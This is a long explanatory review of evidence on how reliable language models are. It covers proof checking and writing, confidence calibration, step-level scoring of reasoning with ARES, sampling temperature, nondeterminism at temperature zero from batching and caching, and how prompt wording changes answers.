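Models are better at checking proofs than at writing them. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote valid proofs for 72% of the PL3 problems and correctly judged 96% of a similar set of 300 finished proofs. But a model that always answered "correct" would have scored 82% on the finished proofs, because only 53 of them contained an error. On those 53, where the model also had to find the faulty line, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 88% and GPT-5.2 scored 64%. GPT-5.2 accepted about 9% of the faulty proofs and rejected 12% of the correct ones, while Gemini 3.1 Pro accepted none of the faulty proofs.

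The strongest models checked proofs of up to about 150 lines about equally well, whatever their length. They struggled with proofs of several hundred lines that had assumptions nested inside other assumptions. Length starts to matter much sooner when models write proofs. In one task, the model has to fill in a missing stretch of a proof about equations, 12 steps long on average. Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded in 82% of cases and the next best model in 62%. Accuracy fell steeply as the gaps grew and as the models had more equations to choose from. With long gaps and many equations, accuracy was close to zero across the models as a whole.

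In another task, the models had to name the equations that justified each step of a finished proof. Gemini 3.1 Pro was right on 98% of the steps but got every step right in only 79% of the proofs. For o4-mini, the figures were 80% and 29%.

Writing out a proof may not improve a model's final answer. Tong, Çakar and Pehlevan (2026), in *Boule or Baguette?*, trained language models of up to 32 billion parameters to decide whether logical statements were true. Some models learned to write a proof before answering and others to answer immediately. On statements that needed longer proofs than any in training, writing the proof helped when the problems were varied and the proofs fairly short, but hurt when the problems were similar and the proofs long. On a set of problems about fitting pigeons into holes, a model with 7 billion parameters did up to 50 percentage points worse when it wrote proofs.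 One reason is that the models sometimes never finished writing.

These small models learned by imitating proofs, so the result may not apply to frontier models, which learn to reason by trial and error. Tong and colleagues also replayed the written proofs in Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs, and found that some proofs with the right answer were invalid, which is relevant to any test that grades only answers.

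If models could tell when their proofs were wrong, users could discard the doubtful ones. In the gap-filling task, each model rated its confidence from 1 to 5, and Arkoudas and Batzoglou converted the ratings to probabilities of 0.05, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 0.95. The expected calibration error is the average absolute difference between each rating's probability and the share of answers given that rating that were correct, weighted by how often the model used the rating.

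The calibration error was 0.12 for GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, 0.13 for Claude Opus 4.5 and above 0.2 for every other model. Most models were overconfident, especially when they gave a confidence of 4 or 5. For example, DeepSeek-V3 labelled 156 of the 200 gaps impossible to fill, typically with a confidence of 4, although only seven were. By contrast, GPT-5.2's answers with a confidence of 5 were correct almost exactly 95% of the time. Gemini 3 Pro filled about as many gaps as GPT-5.2 but was less well calibrated, with an error of 0.27.

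These errors may come partly from the conversion. The instructions described a 4 as strong but not full confidence, and the researchers chose to equate that with 0.75. But no reasonable conversion would make the worst models well calibrated, since their confidence was off by 70 to 90 percentage points.

### Scoring steps in ordinary language

Most of the reasoning people want from models is in ordinary language, which no proof checker can read. A common substitute is to show a language model the whole argument and ask it to judge each step, but a wrong step can make later ones look right. *Probabilistic Soundness Guarantees in LLM Reasoning Chains* (You, Xue and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a model starts from x/(3x − 7) = 2/5. The model miscopies 2/5 as 3/5, makes an arithmetic mistake that gives 5x = 9x − 20, and concludes that x = 5. The correct answer is 14, but the last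 step follows from the one before, so a judge that reads everything together may accept it.

You and colleagues propose a method called ARES, which scores each step using only the earlier statements that it has provisionally accepted. It relies on an entailment model, which is a language model that takes some premises and a claim and returns a probability that the premises entail the claim. ARES goes through the argument many times. On each pass it does the following:

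1. It includes each starting statement with a probability set in advance, which is 1 if the statement is certain.
2. It asks the entailment model how probable it is that the statements included so far entail the next step.
3. It includes that step with the probability it has just received, and moves on to the next one.

A step's final score is the average of the probabilities it received over all passes. In an invented example, the entailment model gives the first step a probability of 0.9, and gives the second step 0.95 if the first is among the premises and 0.1 if it isn't. The second step's score is then 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.865. If the first step's probability were 0.2, the second step's score would drop to 0.27, even though the inference between them is just as good.

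With enough steps there are too many combinations of accepted and rejected statements to try them all, which is why ARES samples them. You and colleagues prove that N passes are enough to bring the scores of all m steps within ε of their exact values, with a probability of at least 1 − δ, if

N ≥ ln(2m/δ) / (2ε²)

For ten steps, an ε of 0.1 and a δ of 0.05, this comes to 300 passes.

The theorem behind the "guarantees" in the paper's title limits how far the sampled scores can be from the scores that unlimited sampling would give. It doesn't guarantee that the entailment model is right. If that model classifies "it rains" as a consequence of "the road is wet", more passes will only make the estimate of the wrong score more precise.

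The experimental results for ARES are mixed. You et al. report F1 scores, which combine the share of flagged steps that are wrong with the share of wrong steps that the method flags. On long artificial arguments, ARES scored 90.3%, 27.6 points ahead of the next best method. On PRMBench, a benchmark of mathematical reasoning steps, asking a model to judge the whole argument worked as well or better. This simple judge scored 64.3% to ARES's 64.0% with GPT-4o-mini, and 67.5% to 63.6% with the smaller Qwen3-4B. ARES therefore seems most useful when an early error affects many later steps and the entailment model is good at judging single steps. ProofGrid's 928 rejected steps suggest that strong models judge single steps well, at least for simple logic.

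### High success rates without a guarantee

Models are no longer unreliable at serious mathematics, although ProofGrid could give that impression. AI agents have solved major open problems. One was the Millennium Prize problem on the Navier–Stokes equations, which asked whether the equations of fluid flow can break down in finite time. Another was a long-standing conjecture that certain random networks have no infinite connected cluster exactly at the threshold where one first becomes possible. Both results also have formal proofs that a machine can check.

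A model can produce the famous proofs and still fail many ProofGrid problems, because a mathematician with a proof checker needs only one of many attempts to succeed, while ProofGrid measures how often a single attempt succeeds. So although the famous proofs show what models can find, readers can't use them to judge how much to trust an unchecked proof.

*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence on unchecked work. It contains 50 unpublished research calculations collected from experts in theoretical physics. A typical problem would take a world expert about a day or less without AI. The problems apply known techniques to new cases, and each has a numerical answer that is hard to guess. Five agents, which could write and run their own programs, attempted every problem once with web access and once without.

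| Agent's model | Correct with web, of 50 | Correct without web, of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 49 | 46 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 46 | 46 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34 | 31 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 27 | 25 |
| GLM 5.3 | 21 | 26 |

Astra's run with web access cost less than $3 per problem. It missed only one problem, which was to find a differential equation that produces a given curve. No other agent solved that problem either. Without the web, Astra missed three more and wrongly declared two of them impossible. Weaker agents made the kind of mistakes that ARES is meant to catch. GLM 5.3, for example, made a sign error early in a set of linked problems and carried it through the rest.

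Astra was right 98% of the time, although nobody had proved that its answers would be right and no proof checker had checked its derivations. High reliability is therefore possible without a guarantee, and for many purposes it is enough. A physicist who would otherwise spend a day on a calculation may reasonably accept a 2% risk of error, particularly if a later measurement or a second method would expose the error.

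Unlike a proof, a success rate is an estimate. With 50 problems, the 95% confidence interval for Astra's success rate runs from about 90% to above 99%. The rate also applies only to problems like these, and a user can't tell from it which answer is wrong. Chandra and colleagues graded only the final answers, so their results don't show how many of the derivations were valid throughout.

The experts' answers were not fully reliable either. At first Astra seemed to have failed several more problems, but when Chandra and colleagues consulted the experts, they found subtle errors in the original solutions. Astra's answer matched the corrected solution in every case, so the original answer key would have produced false rejects.

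False accepts are harder to find this way. A disagreement between the agent and the key gives researchers a reason to look again, but if both contain the same mistake, the answer counts as correct. Some of the experts had used AI tools to solve their own problems, which makes shared mistakes more plausible.

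## Sampling temperature and repeatability

A success rate such as Astra's 98% depends on both the model and its decoding settings, the best known of which is temperature. A low temperature improves accuracy for some models and tasks but not for others. Even a temperature of zero, which people often choose for accuracy or repeatability, doesn't guarantee that identical requests will get the same answer.

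### How temperature changes the probabilities

The temperature T divides every score before the softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

p(token i) = exp(zᵢ / T) / (exp(z₁ / T) + exp(z₂ / T) + … + exp(z_K / T))

For three tokens with scores of 2, 1 and 0, this gives:

| Temperature | Token with score 2 | Token with score 1 | Token with score 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.867 | 0.117 | 0.016 |
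| 1 | 0.665 | 0.245 | 0.090 |
| 2 | 0.506 | 0.307 | 0.186 |

Temperature changes the gaps between the tokens' probabilities but not their order. The ratio of two tokens' probabilities is exp((zᵢ − zⱼ)/T), so halving the temperature squares the ratio. Here the top token is 2.7 times as probable as the second at T = 1, and 7.4 times as probable at T = 0.5. At very high temperatures, all three probabilities approach one third. At T = 0 the formula would divide by zero, so software uses greedy decoding instead.

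In the rain example, sampling picked "dry" in about five of 1,000 runs. A temperature of 0.5 reduces that to about three in 100,000, and a temperature of 2 raises it to 51 in 1,000.

Lowering the temperature helps there only because the model's most probable word is right. Suppose instead that a model assigns a probability of 0.6 to a wrong answer and 0.4 to the right one. Sampling then produces the right answer 40% of the time at T = 1 and 31% of the time at T = 0.5, and greedy decoding never produces it.

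Greedy decoding can also miss the most probable text overall, because it chooses one token at a time and never revisits a choice. Suppose one possible first token has a probability of 0.6 and its most probable continuation has a probability of 0.5, while for another first token these probabilities are 0.4 and 0.9. Greedy decoding picks the first of these tokens and produces a text with a probability of 0.30, although the other text has a probability of 0.36.

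Developers often combine temperature with a cut-off such as top-k, top-p or min-p. Min-p keeps only tokens whose probability is at least a set fraction of the top token's. In the rain example at T = 1, a min-p of 0.1 removes tokens with a probability below 0.093 and leaves only "wet", while a top-p of 0.95 leaves "wet" and "slippery".

The recommended temperature for recent models is usually above zero. In *Blind Men and the Elephant*, Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026) followed each model's recommended settings, which were a temperature of 1 and a top-p of 0.95 for the Qwen3.5, Qwen3.6 and Gemma 4 families. According to *M-GATE* (2026), a benchmark of grammar and translation, some models don't accept temperature zero while step-by-step reasoning is on.

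### One question at many temperatures

In *One Temperature to Rule Them All?*, Orly, Shem-Ur and Oz (2026) report the most detailed measurements of how temperature affects success. They tested four models, the largest with 20 billion parameters, on three benchmarks: programming, mathematics, and multiple-choice questions about what characters in a story believe about each other's beliefs. For each question, they typically drew 1,500 answers at each of 16 to 38 temperatures between 0.075 and 4.2, and graded them automatically.

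Almost every question followed one of two curves. On some, the success rate started at 100% at temperature zero and fell as the temperature rose. On the others, it started at 0%, rose to a single peak and then fell.

Without outside sources of randomness, greedy decoding gives the same answer every time, so the success rate at temperature zero must be either 0% or 100%. At very high temperatures the model produces nearly random tokens, and the success rate approaches zero. A curve with these ends and only one peak must have one of the two shapes. Orly and colleagues observed that there is only one peak, but they don't claim to have proved it for all models.

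For many of the questions that greedy decoding gets wrong, accuracy peaks at a temperature just above zero. These are usually easy questions where the greedy path happens to lead to a wrong answer, and a little randomness is enough to get off it.

### The best temperature depends on the number of attempts

On a hypothetical benchmark with two questions, a model answers the first correctly every time at temperature 0 and 90% of the time at temperature 1. It never answers the second correctly at temperature 0, but does so 5% of the time at temperature 1.

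| | Temperature 0 | Temperature 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Average success with one attempt | 50% | 47.5% |
| Average success with 20 attempts | 50% | 82% |

Temperature 0 is slightly better for a single attempt, but temperature 1 is much better with 20 attempts and a checker that identifies a correct answer, because the second question then has a 64% chance of being answered correctly at least once.

Orly and colleagues found the same dependence on real benchmarks. They define a question's hardness as

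H = −1 / ln(1 − P)

where P is the success rate of one attempt at the best temperature for that question. This is the number of attempts that gives a chance of about 63% of solving it. A question with a success rate of 1% has a hardness of about 100.

The choice of temperature matters most for questions that a model gets right about once in the number of attempts it is given. With 100 attempts, the model will almost certainly solve a question that it gets right half the time and almost certainly won't solve one that it gets right once in a million, so small changes in either rate make no practical difference. To choose a good temperature, a user therefore needs to know how many attempts the model will get, but not how hard each question is.

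An earlier study by Wu, Mirhoseini and Tambe (2025), *On the Role of Temperature Sampling in Test-Time Scaling*, recommended using many temperatures for each question. They tested four Qwen3 models of up to 8 billion parameters on five benchmarks, drawing 1,024 answers per question at each of twelve temperatures from 0.1 to 1.2, plus one greedy answer. Together, these answers raised the share of questions solved by 7.3 percentage points over 1,024 answers at a temperature of 0.6. Wu and colleagues concluded that models solve different hard questions at different temperatures.

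The 7.3-point gain overstates the benefit of mixing, since the mixture had about twelve times as many attempts. Wu and colleagues made a fairer comparison for one model on 30 competition problems. After they excluded correct answers with invalid reasoning, increasing the attempts at a single temperature from 1,024 to 13,312 solved no more problems. Mixing temperatures raised the score by 6.7 points, or only two problems.

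Some of the apparent differences between temperatures could also be due to chance. In one reported example, a model solved a problem in two of 1,024 attempts at a temperature of 0.7 and in none at 0.9. If the true success rate were 2 in 1,024 at both temperatures, 1,024 attempts would still produce no successes about 13% of the time. With many hard problems and a dozen temperatures, some such cases are bound to occur.

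Xu, Yan and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in *Phantom Gains* by running the same model twice on 60 competition problems, at the same temperature and with 128 attempts per problem each time. The second run solved seven of the 25 problems that the first run had left unsolved.

When Orly and colleagues gave each strategy the same number of attempts, the best possible mixture of temperatures beat every fixed temperature by about 10% for at least some numbers of attempts. But most of this advantage disappeared when they allowed a different single temperature for each number of attempts.

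Mixing temperatures helps so little because it splits the attempts. Suppose two questions have different best temperatures. Each question is solved in 2% of attempts at its own best temperature, in 1.5% at a temperature halfway between the two, and practically never at the other question's best temperature. With 100 attempts at the halfway temperature, each question has a 78% chance of being solved. With 50 attempts at each of the two best temperatures, the chance is only 64%. Splitting is better only if the success rate at the halfway temperature is less than about half the peak rate. Hard questions have a narrower range of good temperatures, but Orly and colleagues found that the range shrinks slowly as difficulty increases, so the ranges of different questions usually still overlap.

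Wu and colleagues divided the attempts evenly over all temperatures, which did slightly worse than a well-chosen single temperature. This is still reasonable for someone who can't run tests to find that temperature, because some attempts always fall in the right temperature range.

Both studies used models that are small by current standards. They also assume a way to pick out a correct answer from the rest, whereas most people ask a question once and use the answer they get.

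### Why studies of single answers disagree

With one attempt per question, raising the temperature has opposite effects on the two kinds of questions that Orly and colleagues found. The model fails on some questions that greedy decoding gets right and succeeds on some that greedy decoding gets wrong. The effect on a benchmark's average depends on the balance of these losses and gains. In the study by Wu and colleagues, they nearly cancelled out, so average accuracy was almost the same at every temperature.

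Pan and colleagues also found that temperature had almost no effect. Their 1,094 questions concern obscure facts on which reputable sources disagree, such as whether Mother Teresa was born on August 26 or August 27, 1910. They counted an answer as complete if it gave every documented version and no wrong one. They compared temperatures 0 and 1 in four open-weight models, changing nothing else. The share of complete answers changed by at most 0.46 percentage points, well within the range of chance.

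Results on engineering problems were different. In *Large Language Models and their Awareness of Mechanics and Spatial Geometry*, Gerstmayr, Weyrer and colleagues (2026) asked models to write programs that simulate mechanical systems, such as a row of hanging spheres that collide. A program counted as correct only if its components, connections, parameters and results matched an expert's version. They tested six models on 1,000 tasks at each of twelve temperatures from 0 to 1.

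Two Gemma 4 models did about equally well at every temperature. Without extended reasoning, the other models did worse as the temperature rose. Ministral 3 dropped the most, from 54% at temperature 0 to 42% at temperature 1. With 1,000 tasks per temperature, chance would rarely produce a difference of more than about four points, but the tasks are variations on only 50 templates, so the real uncertainty is somewhat larger. One model, gpt-oss:20b, improved as the temperature rose when Gerstmayr and colleagues let it reason for longer.

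The form of the answer probably explains part of the disagreement. Pan and colleagues told the models to answer in at most three sentences, and a fact can be worded in many ways. In code, a single wrong token can make the whole program fail. If each token in a 500-token program has a 1 in 2,000 chance of being a fatal mistake, 22% of such programs fail. If a lower temperature cuts that chance to 1 in 10,000, only 5% fail.

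Reasoning may reduce the damage, because a model that writes out its reasoning first has a chance to correct a bad step. But neither length nor reasoning explains the Gemma 4 results, since those models wrote the same programs without reasoning and with no loss in performance. Gerstmayr and colleagues attribute this partly to the design of these newer models, whose developers recommend high temperatures. If a model already gives nearly all its probability to the right tokens, raising the temperature to 1 does little harm.

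Other studies are too small to contribute much. In *Temperature-Dependent Performance of Prompting Strategies in Extended Reasoning Large Language Models*, Salah and Muneer (2026) tested Grok-4.1 on 39 olympiad-level problems at four temperatures. They used two prompts, with reasoning on and off, and drew one answer for each combination. The table gives the number of correct answers.

| Temperature | Without reasoning, of 78 | With reasoning, of 78 | Total, of 156 |
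|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 | 42 | 49 |
| 0.4 | 6 | 44 | 50 |
| 0.7 | 7 | 43 | 50 |
| 1 | 3 | 43 | 46 |

These totals are too close together to support Salah and Muneer's conclusion that moderate temperatures work best overall. The 95% confidence interval for 50 out of 156 runs is about 25% to 40%, and all four totals lie well inside it. Reliably detecting a true difference as small as that between 50 and 46 would take about 5,000 independent answers at each temperature.

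The reported benefit of reasoning grows from a factor of 6 at temperature zero to a factor of 14.3 at temperature 1. The factor more than doubled because the number of correct answers without reasoning fell from seven to three, while the number with reasoning barely changed, from 42 to 43. Reasoning clearly helps a great deal at every temperature in the table.

Two temperatures can give the same average accuracy but differ greatly in how consistent the answers are. Suppose greedy decoding always gets the same half of a benchmark's questions right and the other half wrong, while sampling at a higher temperature gets every question right half the time. Both average 50%. But the probability that three attempts at a question all succeed, averaged over the benchmark, is 50% for greedy decoding and 12.5% for sampling. The lower temperature would be better for a user who needs consistent behavior,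 provided that greedy decoding gives the same answer every time.

### Why temperature zero doesn't guarantee the same answer

Lowering the temperature to zero makes answers much more alike. In *Quantifying non-deterministic drift in large language models*, Nicholson (2026) sent each prompt 20 or 30 times to two older models, GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.1 8B. At a temperature of 0.7, almost every run produced a new text. At zero, the number of distinct texts averaged 24% of the number of runs for GPT-4o mini (about seven texts in 30 runs) and 9% for Llama.

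Greedy decoding involves no random draw, so the differences between runs must come from the scores, which vary because of the way computers add numbers. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) points out that a random seed, which makes ordinary sampling repeatable, has no effect here.

Computers store most numbers with a limited number of digits and round off the rest. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and has to add 1,230, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1,230 + 4, it gets 1,234, which rounds to 1,230, and adding the other 4 gives 1,230 again. If it starts with 4 + 4, it gets 8, and 1,230 + 8 is 1,238, which rounds to 1,240. The total depends on the order of the additions. Real hardware keeps more digits, but a language model adds a great many numbers to produce each score.

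Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 article by an AI company, gives evidence against many engineers' assumption that the order varies because the cores of a graphics processor (GPU) work in parallel and finish in an unpredictable order. Repeating the same large matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a GPU gave exactly the same result every time. The calculations a model performs to produce a token normally avoid operations whose result depends on which core finishes first.

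A server processes requests together in groups called batches, which are larger when the server is busy. The routines that run on a GPU, known as kernels, are written for speed and divide up their sums differently for small and large batches. The order of the additions in one user's request, and therefore the last digits of the scores, depends on how many other people are using the service at that moment. The server would give exactly the same answers if it received exactly the same set of requests again, but no user controls what other users send.

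These tiny differences usually have no effect because the top token is far enough ahead, but they can matter when two tokens are nearly tied. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, compared a small model's scores when it processed each text alone and in a batch of 32. The top token changed at 62 of 32,640 positions, or 0.19%. All 62 changes occurred where the top two scores were less than 0.05 apart. At T = 1, a gap that size makes the first token only about 5% more probable than the second. When the model processed the texts alone a second time, nothing changed.

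A change at one position affects everything after it, so even a rate of 0.19% per token can matter for whole answers. In a later experiment by Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty, the answers were about 120 tokens long, and 53.8% of them differed between the two batch sizes.

Thinking Machines Lab showed the effect on a much larger model. It sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero to a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters, generating 1,000 tokens each time. The model produced 80 different texts, and the most common appeared 78 times. All 1,000 responses had the same first 102 tokens, including the statement that Feynman was born on May 11, 1918. They first differed at his birthplace, which 992 gave as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

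Xu and colleagues tested whether batching explains why results differ between runs at temperature zero. They ran an 8-billion-parameter model on 200 mathematics problems, twice with 64 requests in progress at once and twice with one request at a time. The model solved 16 of the problems in only one of the two runs with 64 requests at once, compared with four when requests were sent one at a time. Batching therefore caused most of the differences but perhaps not all. The model ran on a hosted service, so even requests sent one at a time may have been batched with other customers' requests.

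Caching can also make repeated runs differ. Servers often cache the results of earlier calculations so that they don't have to reprocess the beginning of a conversation at every turn. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) describes tests in which requests were sent one at a time, which rules out any effect of batching. The runs repeated token for token with the cache off, but using the cache could change the output. The effect was larger when the model was quantized, meaning that its weights were stored with fewer digits. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) notes that differences in scheduling, numerical precision and software versions can also change the order of calculation, so fixing the batch size doesn't guarantee an exact repeat.

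In an agent, a changed token can alter a tool call and therefore the rest of the run. *Quantization Thresholds Replicate, Failure Modes Do Not* (2026) describes tests at temperature zero in which agents received some prompts twice within the same series. The raw outputs were identical in only 100 of 180 pairs. In some of the other pairs, one run left out the formatting that marks a tool call, or reached the same tools by a different route. But when the researchers repeated a series of 80 runs from the beginning, all 80 outputs were the same as before. The differences may therefore depend on a prompt's position in the series rather than on chance, which fits Thinking Machines Lab's explanation.

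If the same conditions affect many requests in the same way, their errors are not independent, so thousands of answers from one session contain less information about the variation than the same number of independent answers would. *The Deterministic Horizon* reports signs of this in its own experiments, where results for groups of questions seemed to shift together between sessions.

A single test can also miss the problem. On one GPU, Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty found that batching changed the gap between the top two scores at more than half of the positions in 256-token texts, but at none in 512-token texts. Someone who tested only the longer texts would conclude that the system was repeatable.

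### Making outputs repeatable

Thinking Machines Lab solved this by writing batch-invariant kernels, which add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. For example, a standard kernel might split attention over 1,000 earlier tokens into four pieces of 250, but use a different number of pieces when the server's load changes. The new kernel always uses pieces of 256 tokens, with a shorter one at the end. With these kernels, all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical.

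The new kernels are slower because they can no longer switch to the fastest method for each batch size. In a test with an 8-billion-parameter model on one GPU, 1,000 answers of about 100 tokens took 26 seconds with the standard software and 55 seconds with the first version of the new kernels. An improved version took 42 seconds, about 60% longer than the standard software, though Thinking Machines Lab had not put much work into optimizing it. SGLang, a program for running language models on servers, has since added a similar optional mode.

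Another option is to calculate with more digits. In one comparison by Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty, the top token changed at 320 of 32,640 positions with bfloat16, a compact number format common in AI. It changed at 45 positions with the more precise float16, and at none with float32, which is more precise still but needs about twice the memory and computation.

Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty also tried to change the model instead of the server. They trained it to avoid near-ties by adding a penalty to the ordinary loss:

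penalty = max(0, m − (z₁ − z₂))

Here z₁ and z₂ are the model's two highest scores, and m is the desired gap between them. There is no penalty if the gap is at least m. To choose m, they measured how much batching shifted the gap and took q as the 99.9th percentile of those shifts. They set m to 2q to allow for the top score falling by q while the second rises by q.

They compared the resulting model with one that had ordinary training on the same school mathematics problems.

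| | Ordinary training | With margin penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Changed tokens | 197 | 128 |
| Answers that differed between batch sizes | 53.8% | 38.1% |
| Correct answers | 35.9% | 33.1% |

The number of changed tokens fell by 35%, and accuracy fell by 2.9 percentage points. A smaller margin reduced the number of changed tokens by only 10% and accuracy by 1.3 points, a drop that could be due to chance.

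More than a third of the answers still differed, and the remaining changes occurred at gaps as large as before. The penalty makes near-ties less common but can't exclude them, and it doesn't change the rounding. A system that needs exactly repeatable output would still have to recalculate doubtful tokens or use batch-invariant kernels. The improvement also didn't carry over from mathematics to programming problems. Because of limited hardware, Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty trained only models of about half a billion parameters or fewer, so it is unclear how well the method would work on larger ones.

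### Repeatable answers and correct answers

The margin penalty widens the lead of whichever token the model already ranks first, whether or not that token is correct. This is enough for repeatability, which only requires one token to rank clearly above the rest. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty first tried to push up the correct token instead, but it often started in third place or lower and ended up close to the top token, which created new near-ties.

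Variation does not imply error. If a model answers "Queens" once and "New York City" another time when asked where Feynman was born, both answers are correct, because Queens is part of New York City. Conversely, a repeatable answer can be wrong. Orly and colleagues found many questions that greedy decoding gets wrong and sampling sometimes gets right. On a perfectly repeatable system, a user who asked such a question at temperature zero would get the same wrong answer every time.

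Exact repeatability lets an engineer reproduce a failure and find its cause, and lets an auditor confirm that a system produced a certain output. However, it applies only to identical prompts, and a small change in wording can still lead to a different answer.

Repeatability also makes it easier to tell whether a change to a model had any effect. When Xu and colleagues tested an unchanged model twice on 200 problems, with one greedy answer each, it seemed to have lost the ability to solve nine problems and gained the ability to solve six. If they had trained the model between the two tests, they might have attributed these differences to the training. They corrected for this without making the system repeatable, by drawing 128 answers to each problem and counting a problem as lost or gained only if its success rate had clearly moved from one side of 50% to the other. By this measure, the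 unchanged model had lost one problem and gained none.

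## How prompt wording changes answers

Repeatable decoding gives the same answer to the same prompt, but people word the same question in many ways. In classical logic, replacing a premise with another that is true in exactly the same cases never changes what the premises entail. For example, "if it rains, the road is wet" and "if the road isn't wet, it isn't raining" are both false only when it rains and the road stays dry. Either of them, combined with "it rains", entails that the road is wet. Adding premises also never removes a conclusion that already followed.

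Prompt sensitivity is the tendency of a language model's answers to change when a prompt is reworded without changing its meaning, or when someone adds irrelevant text. It can occur because the model's probabilities depend on the exact tokens of the prompt, and nothing in the calculation forces two prompts with the same meaning to produce the same distribution.

Adding text to a question to see whether a model's answer changes is a fair test only if the original question already determines the answer, as a school arithmetic problem does. Otherwise, the added text can justify a different answer. For example, a wet road is likely to be slippery, but learning that the council gritted it is a good reason to stop expecting that.

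### One question in several wordings

Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Same Question, Different Answers*, tested 13 models on samples from four benchmarks. SimpleQA and TruthfulQA contain factual questions, GSM8K contains school mathematics problems, and MATH-500 contains harder ones. They produced the paraphrases in four steps:

1. GPT-4.1-mini rewrote each question several times, each time with a hint such as reordering the clauses or using a polite tone.
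2. A filter removed rewrites that shared 80% or more of their words with the original.
3. GPT-4.1-mini judged whether each remaining rewrite asked for exactly the same information.
4. A separate entailment model checked that the original and the rewrite each entailed the other.

Human annotators then compared about 1,250 pairs of questions and agreed with the automatic procedure in 92% to 98% of cases, depending on the benchmark.

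The models answered in their own words with deterministic decoding, so that differences between answers would come from the prompt's wording and not from random sampling. This works less well for the four GPT models, which ran on hosted services where identical requests can get different answers.

Suppose a model answers the original wording of a question correctly, and then gets two of four paraphrases right. Faghih and colleagues' measures give the following values for this question:

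| Measure | What it records | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Original accuracy | whether the original wording gets a correct answer | 1 |
| Average accuracy | the share of all wordings that get one | 3/5 |
| Any-correct accuracy | whether at least one wording gets one | 1 |
| All-correct accuracy | whether every wording gets one | 0 |

A benchmark score is the average of these values over all questions. Any-correct and all-correct accuracy resemble pass@k and pass^k, but use different wordings instead of repeated attempts. They also depend on the number of wordings.

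Two further measures compare labels, which for factual questions are "correct", "incorrect" and "not attempted". A mismatch occurs when the label for the original wording differs from the most common label for the question. A set of wordings is conflicting if it gets at least two different labels. The example above is a conflicting set but not a mismatch, because the original wording's label, "correct", is also the most common one.

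### Stable averages and changing answers

Average accuracy usually stayed within 5 percentage points of original accuracy, and the largest difference was 7.3 points. The other measures show much more variation. These are some of the results for TruthfulQA, in percent:

| Model | Original | Average | Any-correct | All-correct | Mismatches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 76.3 | 73.7 | 85.7 | 58.5 | 9.1 |
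| GPT-4o | 56.6 | 55.8 | 72.2 | 40.2 | 16.4 |
| Qwen3 32B | 65.2 | 61.3 | 75.5 | 44.1 | 13.7 |
| Qwen3 32B, with reasoning | 81.8 | 80.3 | 87.6 | 69.8 | 9.5 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 16.9 | 18.3 | 37.4 | 7.0 | 23.1 |

GPT-4.1's any-correct accuracy is 27 points above its all-correct accuracy, so it answered more than a quarter of the questions correctly under some wordings and incorrectly under others.

Average accuracy can hide the effect of rewording a question because gains and losses cancel out. Qwen3 1.7B answered 65 of 385 questions correctly in their original wording, and "correct" was also the most common label across wordings for 65 questions. But the rates that Faghih and colleagues report imply that the model lost 22 of the original 65 and gained 22 others, and that it switched between a wrong answer and no answer on another 45.

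Across all models and benchmarks, the highest mismatch rate was 23% and the highest share of conflicting sets was 47%, both from small Qwen models. GPT-4.1's mismatch rate was 3% on GSM8K, 5% on MATH-500 and 14% on SimpleQA.

Some of these mismatches come from faulty paraphrases. When Faghih and colleagues kept only the GSM8K paraphrases that GPT-5 also accepted as equivalent, agreement with human annotators rose from 92.4% to about 97.7%. The mismatch rate then fell from 3.1% to 2.0% for GPT-4.1 and from 2.7% to 1.4% for GPT-4.1-mini. GPT-3.5's rate hardly changed from 12.7%. Faulty paraphrases may therefore explain a third to a half of the apparent instability of strong models on easy problems. The size of the remaining gap on GSM8K is also uncertain, because the paper gives two different all-correct figures for GPT-4.1, 70.0% and 87.2%.

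Memorization of test questions can't fully explain the results. A model that had only memorized the original wordings would do worse on paraphrases, but many answers changed from incorrect to correct. Of the TruthfulQA questions that GPT-4.1 failed in their original wording, 13.5% had "correct" as their most common label across wordings.

A model that answers a question correctly in some wordings might do better if it considers several wordings at once. Faghih and colleagues had seven models write their own paraphrases of SimpleQA questions and then give one final answer to each question. Six of the seven gave more correct answers, but several also gave many more wrong ones. The table shows results for four of the models, as percentages of questions.

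| Model | Correct before | Correct after | Wrong before | Wrong after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 39.4 | 41.8 | 50.0 | 50.2 |
| GPT-3.5 | 9.2 | 12.3 | 39.5 | 68.2 |
| Qwen3 8B | 2.7 | 4.0 | 48.3 | 76.3 |
| GPT-4o | 20.9 | 18.4 | 25.5 | 18.9 |

GPT-3.5 mostly stopped giving "I don't know" responses, and its accuracy on the questions it answered fell from 19% to 15%. Only GPT-4.1 shows a gain with almost no drawback, and that gain is small.

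All 13 models are much older than today's best. In these tests, larger models were more consistent than smaller ones, and reasoning before answering also improved consistency, so current models probably change their answers less often. New measurements are needed to find out how much less often.

### Formatting, order and irrelevant text

Formatting can also change a model's answers, even when every word stays the same. In 2023, Sclar and colleagues varied only features such as separators, capitalization and spacing, and found accuracy differences of up to 76 points between equivalent formats, according to Sadrieh's *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026). In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) labelled the options of a multiple-choice science test with numbers instead of letters, which completely reversed the ranking of four open-weight models.

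The wording of the wrong options in a multiple-choice question can also affect a model's accuracy. *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026) reports that paraphrasing only those options lowered accuracy on an easy science benchmark by about 12% to 13% for models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters. Frontier models behaved similarly.

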